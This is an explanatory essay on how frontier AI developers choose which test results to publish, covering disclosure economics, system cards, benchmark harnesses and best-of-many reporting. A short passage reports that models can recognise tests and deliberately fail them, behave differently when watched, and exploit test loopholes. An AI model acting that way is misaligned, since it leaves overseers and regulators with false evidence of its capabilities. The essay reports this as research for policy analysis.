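# Selective publication of frontier AI capabilities and the rules on disclosure

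## What frontier developers publish and what they keep

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write software, summarise research and answer chemistry questions. Frontier developers test their models before release and choose which results to publish, within limits that legislators have only recently begun to set. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such models from March 2025, built by eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Legislators define frontier developers more precisely, by the amount of computing a company used in training and sometimes also by its revenue.

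Much of what the public learns about a new model on the day it appears comes from the company that made it. Economists call such a situation an *information asymmetry*, where one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. The textbook case is a used-car seller who knows the condition of the gearbox when the buyer does not. In *selective disclosure*, the better-informed party publishes some relevant results and withholds others, so that readers see an unrepresentative part, even though every published sentence may be true. Openly declining to discuss a subject is milder, because readers at least know what they are missing.

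### The documents

Frontier developers publish five main kinds of document about their models.

| Document | Contents | Author | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method or experiment, ideally in enough detail for others to repeat it | Company researchers, sometimes with academics | Whenever the researchers and their employer choose |
| Technical report | An account of one model: its training, test scores and limitations | The developer | Usually with the model's release |
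| System card | Tests of one model's capabilities and risks, and the safeguards around it | The developer, sometimes with material from outside testers | Usually at release |
| Safety framework | Dangerous capability levels, and what the company will do when a model reaches one | The developer | Once, with later revisions |
| Risk report | An argument that the risks from the company's models, including unreleased ones, are acceptable | The developer, sometimes with outside review | Periodically |

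System cards and technical reports are not always separate documents. OpenAI put the system card for GPT-4 in the same file as the technical report, after the appendix. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, uses "system card" in an older sense, for a document that traces how several models work together on a task such as ranking. Frontier developers mostly use the term for a report on testing and risk.

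A safety framework sets out what a company promises to do in the future, while a system card reports findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define a dangerous level of capability, and what the company commits to do when a model reaches that level.

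Risk reports are newer still. Anthropic made them a regular duty in version 3.0 of its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists their intended contents as facts about the models, threat models (accounts of how harm could come about), evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions, with a new report every three to six months. A risk report describes the company's position on a given date rather than at a launch, so it can cover models that no customer has used. It can also have a private version and a redacted public one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has separate sections on redactions and external review.

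### From model cards to GPT-4

The system card descends from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages. The team, most of whom worked at Google, worried about uneven errors. Commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionate mistakes on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only after the systems were in use. A model card would therefore list the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and separate results for each group of people. The sample card for a smile detector showed that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than it was for other groups.

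Mitchell and her co-authors did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they acknowledged that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not, and suggested third-party audits as a complement.

A few months later, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model at all. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described the model's abilities at length and included its scores. But OpenAI withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released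 a much smaller model and a technical paper instead, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also repeated a forecast from its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing over time.

Academic specialists in language processing generally objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported two of their complaints: that the model was nothing special, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity.

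OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters came out in February, May and August, and the full version in November. In the meantime, four outside research groups studied the model, which OpenAI supplied under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. OpenAI's staff watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but saw minimal evidence of attempts. That result reveals little, because they could have seen the same thing whether the delay worked or the danger was never large. The team also conceded that it could not easily observe skilled criminals or states. Students elsewhere had meanwhile replicated the model, and one group published its version, partly to show that replication was feasible.

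In March 2023, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 without explaining how it had built the model. It had earlier withheld GPT-2 while explaining roughly what it was. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes many results, among them a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, around the 10th. The report has one short paragraph on how the model was built. In it, OpenAI named the general design and the broad sources of data but declined to give the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI promised further technical details to some third parties.

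The paragraph gives two reasons, competition and safety, without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily about competition, since OpenAI did not want rivals to copy the achievement quickly, and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. Commercial and protective secrecy can lead to the same omissions, and readers know which motive mattered more in this case only because Sutskever volunteered it.

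OpenAI was not the only developer to publish selectively. NTIA compared the documents that several developers had issued by early 2024 and found no common standard. Meta's model card for its first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, to the half per cent. A few months later, Meta said only that Llama 2 was trained on a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from Meta's own products. Google's model card for PaLM 2 covered intended uses and known limitations but said little about training data, whereas BigScience, a research collaboration, issued a detailed list of data sources for its model BLOOMZ. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the systems, but NTIA complained that readers cannot tell whether it does, and so cannot distinguish what a company is hiding from what it does not know.

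### Three gaps

"Lack of transparency" covers several separate problems, with separate remedies.

The *model gap* is the difference between the models a company has and the models it has released. For nine months in 2019, OpenAI had the full GPT-2 while the public could use only smaller versions. People knew about the gap because OpenAI had announced the full model, though no law required it to. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies still have internal systems more capable than those available to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish information about such systems' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance.

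The *publication gap* lies between the evidence a company holds and the evidence it publishes. A chart in the GPT-4 report makes a neat example. OpenAI wanted to show that it could forecast the model's performance from much smaller ones, so it fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing used in training, L is the model's prediction error, and c is the part of the error that no amount of computing removes. The forecast for GPT-4, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, was very accurate. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computing equals 1. A reader can see how many times smaller the other models were and cannot see how much computing any of them used. OpenAI must have had the absolute figures to draw the chart.

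The *verification gap* is the difference between what a company publishes and what an outsider can check. The same chart is an example. OpenAI measured the prediction error on a dataset derived from its own internal code, a sensible choice because the dataset was convenient, large and absent from the training data. However, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement, so although the forecast may well have succeeded, outsiders have to trust OpenAI's report of it. The exam scores are easier to test, because OpenAI took the exams from publicly available materials and anyone with access to the model can set it similar questions.

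Progress on one gap does not necessarily narrow the others. A duty to publish a system card at release does not cover models kept inside the company, and a card can run to hundreds of pages without a single result that an outsider could reproduce. Risk reports do address unreleased models, and GovAI considers them valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic took a step on this in April 2026, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over appointments to the company's board, to request external review of the reports and approve the reviewers. How much a reviewer learns and how much of that reaches the public are separate matters, as the work of the evaluation organisation METR at Anthropic illustrates.

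### What developers know and policymakers do not

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest official account of the problem. The governments that met at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit mandated it, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. It makes no policy recommendations, so its description of the problem carries some weight with readers who disagree about the remedy.

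Bengio and colleagues name three things that developers know and outsiders generally do not: what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model performed on internal tests. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons for keeping training data private, such as intellectual property, competitive position and the security of the model, but add that secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Secrecy also makes it harder for auditors to judge how the data affected a model's safety. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

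Outsiders who doubt a published result about a frontier model cannot try to repeat it, as they could in most sciences, because it costs too much. Developing a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Models whose weights (their trained parameters) anyone can download allow some independent study, and the report counts their spread as an improvement, but they do not help outsiders study the systems that companies keep to themselves.

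Policymakers also lack some information because developers do not have it themselves. Bengio and colleagues list gaps in scientific understanding alongside information asymmetries among four sets of difficulties. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Tests before release do not reliably show how a model will behave in the world, and some models behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Full disclosure would therefore show policymakers what developers are unsure of as well as what they know. That would still be useful, since a regulator who sees a confident summary may not realise how weak the tests behind it were.

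### Decisions that depend on the developer's facts

Selective publication matters for governance when public decisions depend on facts that only the developer holds. Many decisions do not depend on such facts. For example, a government office choosing a writing assistant can try the released products and compare them.

Where a law defines the companies it regulates by training compute, the regulator needs that figure to decide whether the law applies, but OpenAI left it out of the GPT-4 report. Companies and governments both judge whether a release is safe enough partly from evaluations, which outsiders can run before release only if the developer grants access. Courts also lack information after something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice when the company's risk management is not fully public. A government that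 wants to prepare hospitals or power grids for more capable attackers would also want to know what the best models can do now, including those that nobody outside the company can use yet.

Bommasani and colleagues identify the worst information deficits in data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment, and effects after deployment. Customers and victims, as well as the company, can see the effects once a model is in use, but evidence about the other three areas starts inside the company.

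The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Waiting makes sense when new research will produce the evidence. But developers already have some of the missing evidence, and a government that waits without a way to obtain it will get only what they choose to publish.

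## Why developers can stay silent without readers assuming the worst

Voluntary publication might still tell a government a good deal. Two economists argued in 1981 that a seller with good results will want to show them, so buyers can work out what the silent sellers are hiding. Grossman's model (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, implies that a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying when disclosure is free and anyone can check a claim afterwards. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts from a buyer but cannot misstate them. If the argument held for frontier AI, a developer would gain nothing by leaving a bad result out of a system card, because every reader would assume the worst.

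### How silence unravels

Grossman's example is a box of apples. The buyer can tell from its size that it holds at most 100 apples, and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may state a number, state a minimum or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have promised more and charged a higher price. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

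Suppose each AI developer has one model whose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and readers value a model at their best estimate of its quality. If no developer published anything, readers would value every model at 50. Developers with models above 50 would gain by publishing, so they would publish. Readers would then value the remaining models at 25, the average of those between 0 and 50. Developers with models between 25 and 50 would now publish too, lowering the estimate to 12.5, and this would continue until every developer with a model above 0 had a reason to publish. Economists call this *unravelling*. It need not take any time, since readers who understand the developers' motives can work out the final result immediately.

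In Milgrom's general proof, any developer can reveal everything, so none will make a report that leads readers to underestimate its quality. Readers who understand the developers' strategy are right on average about the developers who make the same report. Since readers underestimate none of these developers, they cannot overestimate any either, so each report reveals the developer's true quality.

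The argument holds without competition or reputation. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet its customers again, because that seller has the strongest temptation to mislead, and found that it would still disclose. The small number of frontier developers therefore doesn't defeat the argument by itself. The assumptions about information are more fragile. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of the idea.

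### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. The cost might be the advantage that a publication gives to rivals. Let it be 20 points, and let t be the quality below which developers stay silent. A developer at t who publishes ends up with t − 20. One who stays silent gets the readers' estimate for all the silent developers, who range from 0 to t and so average t/2. At the threshold the two choices are equally good:

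t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Two-fifths of developers stay silent. Readers correctly infer that these developers' models average 20 points, though almost every one of the models is above or below that. A developer at 35 would like to correct readers, because they undervalue its model by 15 points, but it would lose 20 points by disclosing. A developer at 5 gains 15 points by staying silent.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, restates Verrecchia's general result that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold. In this example the threshold is twice the cost, so nobody publishes at a cost of 50. Richarson also describes Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold is higher when information is less precise, because withholding vague evidence does a company less harm.

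That finding matters for AI because tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave. Suppose a test is so noisy that its best result raises readers' estimate only to 75 and its worst lowers it only to 25, with results spread evenly between. If publishing still costs 20, developers publish only results that would raise the estimate above 65, and the share who stay silent doubles from 40 to 80 per cent.

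The cost of disclosure can also fall over time, for example as rivals catch up. Christina Zhu's slides on Verrecchia's 1983 paper link this to late reporting by companies. As the cost falls, the disclosure threshold falls too, and a company publishes a result it had held back.

### When the developer may have no evidence

In 1985 Ronald Dye, another accounting theorist, showed that silence can survive even if publishing is free, provided that readers are unsure whether the company has anything to publish. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has tested its model. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no results, and their models are worth 50 on average. Of the other 50, those with results below the threshold t stay silent. There are t/2 of them, and their models are worth t/2 on average. Readers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value a silent developer at the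 average of both:

estimate = (50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) / (50 + t/2)

A developer at the threshold, t, does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so readers' estimate for a silent developer must equal t. That gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41.

About 71 of the 100 developers are silent, and 21 of those are hiding a result. Readers know that some are hiding results, so they lower their estimate of the whole group's average quality from 50 to 41. The 21 have an average quality of only about 21, so silence doubles the apparent quality of their models. Because of them, readers underrate the 50 developers who have no results to disclose.

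Silence protects developers unless readers are close to certain that they have results. If readers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a developer has results, the threshold for publishing is still 24, and at 99 per cent it is 9. Doubt about whether results exist and the cost of publishing also reinforce each other. With a 50 per cent chance that a developer has results and a publishing cost of 20, only developers above about 63 publish.

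A developer with many results can also publish only the best ones. In Milgrom's analysis, a buyer can absorb only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Ten test scores scattered at random between 0 and 100 will average about 50, while the best three will average about 82. Readers can allow for this if they know how many tests the developer ran. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the three scores are typical.

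### Readers in a laboratory

These models all assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or hide it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. Showing the number was free and receivers knew that every sender had one, so neither Verrecchia's explanation nor Dye's could account for silence. In theory, senders should have shown every number above 1, and receivers should have assumed that any hidden number was a 1.

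Senders instead showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. On average, senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately, and those who expected more generous guesses hid more. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many believed that the hidden numbers were better than they were. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the receivers as partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and what the sender chooses to show.

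A minority of trusting readers is enough to stop the unravelling. In the 0-to-100 example, with free publication and certain evidence, suppose a quarter of readers assume a silent developer is average, at 50, while the rest correctly estimate it at t/2, where t is the threshold below which developers stay silent. The threshold then rises from 0 to 20, because t = ¼ × 50 + ¾ × t/2.

Guessing numbers for small sums is very different from buying shares in an AI company, and professional investors may well be warier than laboratory subjects. But the game was also easier than reading a system card. Receivers knew the possible values, what the sender wanted and that a blank meant something was missing. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that sellers in many markets hold checkable facts about several attributes, whereas these senders had only one. A model has dozens of abilities,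 and a reader may not notice that a card omits one. Jin and colleagues found that players who did not get repeated feedback were too trusting. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a developer left out.

### Two audiences who want different things

Frontier AI fits the original assumptions poorly. Publishing details can help rivals and attackers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) write in *AI Governance through Markets* that fuller disclosure allows more outside scrutiny but risks exposing proprietary technology. Outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's measurements, and they usually have to trust its account of which tests it ran.

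The apple box example also assumes that every buyer wants more apples, so buyers know which way the seller would like to mislead them and can correct for it. Greater capability in an AI model is good news to customers and investors but may alarm a regulator, so there is no single worst case for all readers to assume. If a developer doesn't say whether its model can break into computer systems, an investor who assumes the worst will conclude that the model is weak, while a regulator who does the same will conclude that it is dangerous.

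A developer would profit if investors overestimated its model and the regulator underestimated it. That is difficult to achieve with a single public statement, because claims that impress customers also alert the regulator. Separate statements make it easier, since a company can describe striking programming results in a launch announcement and write in its risk documents that tests did not establish a dangerous ability. Both statements may be true, and each audience may read only the one addressed to it. Calling a model dangerous can also advertise it, as some academics suspected when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. This does not prove that any particular developer has misled anyone, but it gives readers a reason to compare what a company tells different people.

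Accounting theorists have used multiple audiences before to explain why companies' disclosures do not unravel, and a variation on the running example shows how it can happen. Let customers value a model at its estimated quality, as before, with certain evidence and free publication. Now add a rule under which any developer that is shown to have a model at 70 or above must adopt safeguards costing it the equivalent of 80 points. The 30 per cent of developers above 70 stay silent to avoid the rule, and the weakest developers stay silent to benefit from their company. If the weak group runs from 0 to t, and the strong group averages 85, then

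t = (t × t/2 + 30 × 85) / (t + 30)

and t is about 47. Only developers between 47 and 70 publish. Roughly two in five of the silent ones have a model that the rule covers, but the regulator cannot tell which, and the rest have nothing to regulate.

The result depends on how much the safeguards cost. If they cost only 30 points, every developer publishes, because a developer at 70 would rather publish and keep 40 points than have customers think its model is worthless. A government may have good reasons to attach heavy consequences to a published capability, but those consequences weaken the incentive to publish and make a legal duty to publish more necessary.

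### What a legal duty could restore

*Verifiability* is the assumption that law can do most to restore. A legislature can require developers to keep test records and show them to an inspector, and it can penalize false statements. Tomei and colleagues see audits as a middle course, in which an independent assessor checks a company's claims without making its technology public. Legislators would also have to define what a developer must report. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim nobody can check because the patient does not know what "best" means. "Safe" has the same problem unless someone specifies the test, and even then the law cannot make a noisy test precise.

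Grossman showed that a warranty can sometimes stand in for disclosure when quality is hard to verify. A car buyer cannot easily inspect the quality of construction but can see whether the car breaks down, and a seller who refuses to guarantee against breakdowns arouses suspicion. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep up sales. These protect the customers who sign the contract but not a stranger harmed by someone else's use of the model, and a company cannot cover losses that exceed its assets.

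Law can also restore *known possession of evidence* by requiring developers to run specified tests and log them. In Dye's model, raising readers' confidence that results exist from 50 to 99 per cent lowers the disclosure threshold from 41 to 9. A duty only to publish existing results would be weaker, because it could discourage testing. When publication is voluntary, a developer that does not yet know its model's quality can expect a valuation of about 59 if it tests, since it can hide a bad result, and 41 if it does not. If a duty to publish existing results were perfectly enforced, readers would know that a silent developer had not tested and would value it at 50. A developer that tested could also expect 50, so it would gain nothing from testing. The law would therefore need to require testing as well as disclosure.

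Penalties for nondisclosure also need care, because they can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. The higher price gives sellers near the threshold a reason to stay silent, since they would owe little if damages depended on how much the buyer had overpaid. A fine paid to the state avoids this problem because it does not compensate buyers. In the 50 per cent example, an expected fine of 10 points for hiding a result would lower the threshold from 41 to about 32.

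Developers still lose something by publishing when the law requires it. In Verrecchia's model, with a loss of 20 points, three-fifths of developers publish voluntarily, and the average across all developers is 38 points. If the law made all of them publish, the average would fall to 30. Readers' estimates were already right on average, so the benefit must come from better decisions about individual models, including decisions that protect people who never bought one. A government can reduce the loss by accepting sensitive evidence in confidence, though the public then learns less.

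A law can reduce how much readers have to work out for themselves, though it cannot make them sceptical. If a developer has to write "we ran this test and are withholding the result" or "we did not run this test", readers no longer have to notice that a result is missing.

A developer's incentive to tell different audiences different things is harder to remove. A law could expose contradictory accounts by requiring the developer to give the regulator the same evidence it gives investors. But the developer would still want high scores on the tests whose results customers read and low scores on the tests that trigger safeguards, and it usually runs both kinds of test.

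## How test results are chosen and reported in system cards

OpenAI's system card for o3, a model it released in April 2025, includes a virology test in which models identify what went wrong in laboratory experiments. OpenAI used it to help judge whether o3 could assist someone making a biological weapon. o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent. o3 was probably better at virology than o1, though a reader would conclude otherwise from these scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the tie came from the format of the questions, which OpenAI had described accurately. The format is one of many choices a developer makes when testing a model and reporting the results, and any of them can push a result up or down without anyone writing something false.

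### The version on test

Developers save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and often keep adjusting the model until shortly before release, so outside testers may see an unfinished version. SecureBio, which tests models on biology, had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. If a developer improves a model after the test, the published score understates what the released model can do. Readers cannot tell whether this happened unless the card identifies the version tested. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

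Scores aimed at customers, by contrast, are more likely to overstate a model's capabilities, because a company can test a version it has tuned for the test and release a different one. Forlini (2026) recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied doing this with Llama 4 in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

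Test results also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them. SecureBio ran its tests with the biological content filter off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its September 2026 flagship model, likewise reports several hacking tests that the company ran without the safeguards customers would face.

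### How hard the tester tries

*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time or extra training. The number of attempts also matters. On SRE-Bench, a test of taking software apart without its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9 to 68.7 per cent. An attacker can usually try again, so the first-attempt figure understates the danger. Readers cannot work out the four-attempt figure from the first-attempt figure alone. If each of Sol's attempts had had an independent 55.9 per cent chance of success, it would have solved 96 per cent of the tasks within four, but it evidently kept failing at the same ones.

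The software around a model, called a *harness*, can matter even more. It determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published two sets of scores for Astra on the day the model launched. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

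| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to also keep the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

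OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), that the standard harness understates its models because it discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with that harness, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, as it does in its own products. OpenAI has a fair point about what customers get. ARC Prize also has a fair reason for using a minimal harness, since models can only be compared if they all work under the same conditions. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system able to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with a minimal harness.

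OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and put its score of 99.9 per cent in a table beside Sol's 7.8 per cent. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol had used the standard one. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. A better harness can also raise the scores of rival models. TNW reports that Nvidia built one in which Claude Opus 5, listed at 30.2 per cent in OpenAI's table, cleared every level.

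ARC Prize called Astra a step change and reported that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more complex. It now plans to publish and label both scores for future models.

### Scores that are too low

If a high score on a test would trigger safeguards, a developer that prefers a low score can get one without lying. A team might spend weeks refining the prompts for a programming test and only an afternoon on those for a weapons test, then report both results accurately. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability, because the testers elicited it badly, or because safeguards interfered.

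A developer can make a model's capability easier to judge by publishing scores at several levels of effort. Astra's scores on the standard harness rose from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum, and were still rising at the last step. A reader who sees all these scores, rather than just one, has reason to suspect that more effort would have raised the score further.

A model may also score too low because it recognises the test and deliberately fails it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model could answer half of a set of hazardous questions, but recognised 60 per cent of the set as a test and deliberately failed those questions, it would score 20 per cent. More attempts at the same questions might not raise its score. Recognising tests could also make a model look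 better behaved than it is. Bengio and colleagues also found models exploiting loopholes in tests, which can raise a score without any gain in the skill being tested.

### Which tests, and in what format

A developer also chooses which tests to run. For example, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had concentrated on biological risks and had not tested for chemical ones.

A test's format also affects its results, as the tie between o3 and o1 illustrates. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that harder version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its ceiling at 59 per cent, so it could not show o3's improvement.

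SecureBio published its advice after the o3 card, so OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not following it. In that card, OpenAI explained why it had made another biology test harder by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. Reed and colleagues object that it did not also explain how the virology test's format might affect the result.

### Reporting the best of many tries

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model and tests them all. Each score can be written as

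score = a + e

where a is the variants' true ability and e is chance error, which comes from the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. The typical size of e is the *standard error*, s. Only about 1 score in 44 will be more than 2s too high. But a developer with 27 tries has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one such score. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then on average

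best of 27 ≈ a + 2s

Reporting only the best of several scores overstates the result, and the first few tries add the most to the error. On average, the best of two scores is about 0.6 standard deviations too high, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of fifty about 2.2.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model on 400 questions, and every variant has a true ability of 60 per cent. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, so the best of the 27 scores will average about 65 per cent. If the developer published only that score with an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, the interval would exclude the true figure about half the time. If it published all 27 scores, readers could average them and get a standard error of less than half a percentage point.

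Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the inflation falls from 2s to 2s√(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a small family of variants. For the average score used in the ranking, it was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of chance and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one of the tests that way, which implies an inflation of about 1.5s and 0.6s respectively. In their illustrative cases, a company that picks the best of 27 related variants needs as big a lead to be convincing as one that picks the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants there were or how alike they are.

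Many published rankings are unreliable even without hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that 391 were too small to be good evidence that the higher-ranked model was better.

Variants may also differ in real ability, so picking the highest scorer partly means picking a better model. If real differences are as large as the chance errors, the winner scores about 2.8s above the average variant, and half of that lead reflects real ability. Testing many variants and releasing the best may be good engineering, but the developer misleads readers when it presents the winning score as though it had tested only one.

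### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking of language models. Visitors type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models in the ranking, and they disclosed this connection.

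Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several variants anonymously and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

The researchers then tried it themselves, submitting two copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the benefit of private testing, but their figures are hard to reconcile. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants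 in another.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. LMArena also argued that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise, and that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new users voted.

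LMArena is more convincing on the size of the effect than on the principle. The confidence intervals in Cohere's experiment were roughly 20 points either way, so with that many votes the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points, far less than 100. But a company that can discard its worse scores still benefits from the noise LMArena described, and in a crowded ranking even a 17-point difference put two identical copies of a model four places apart.

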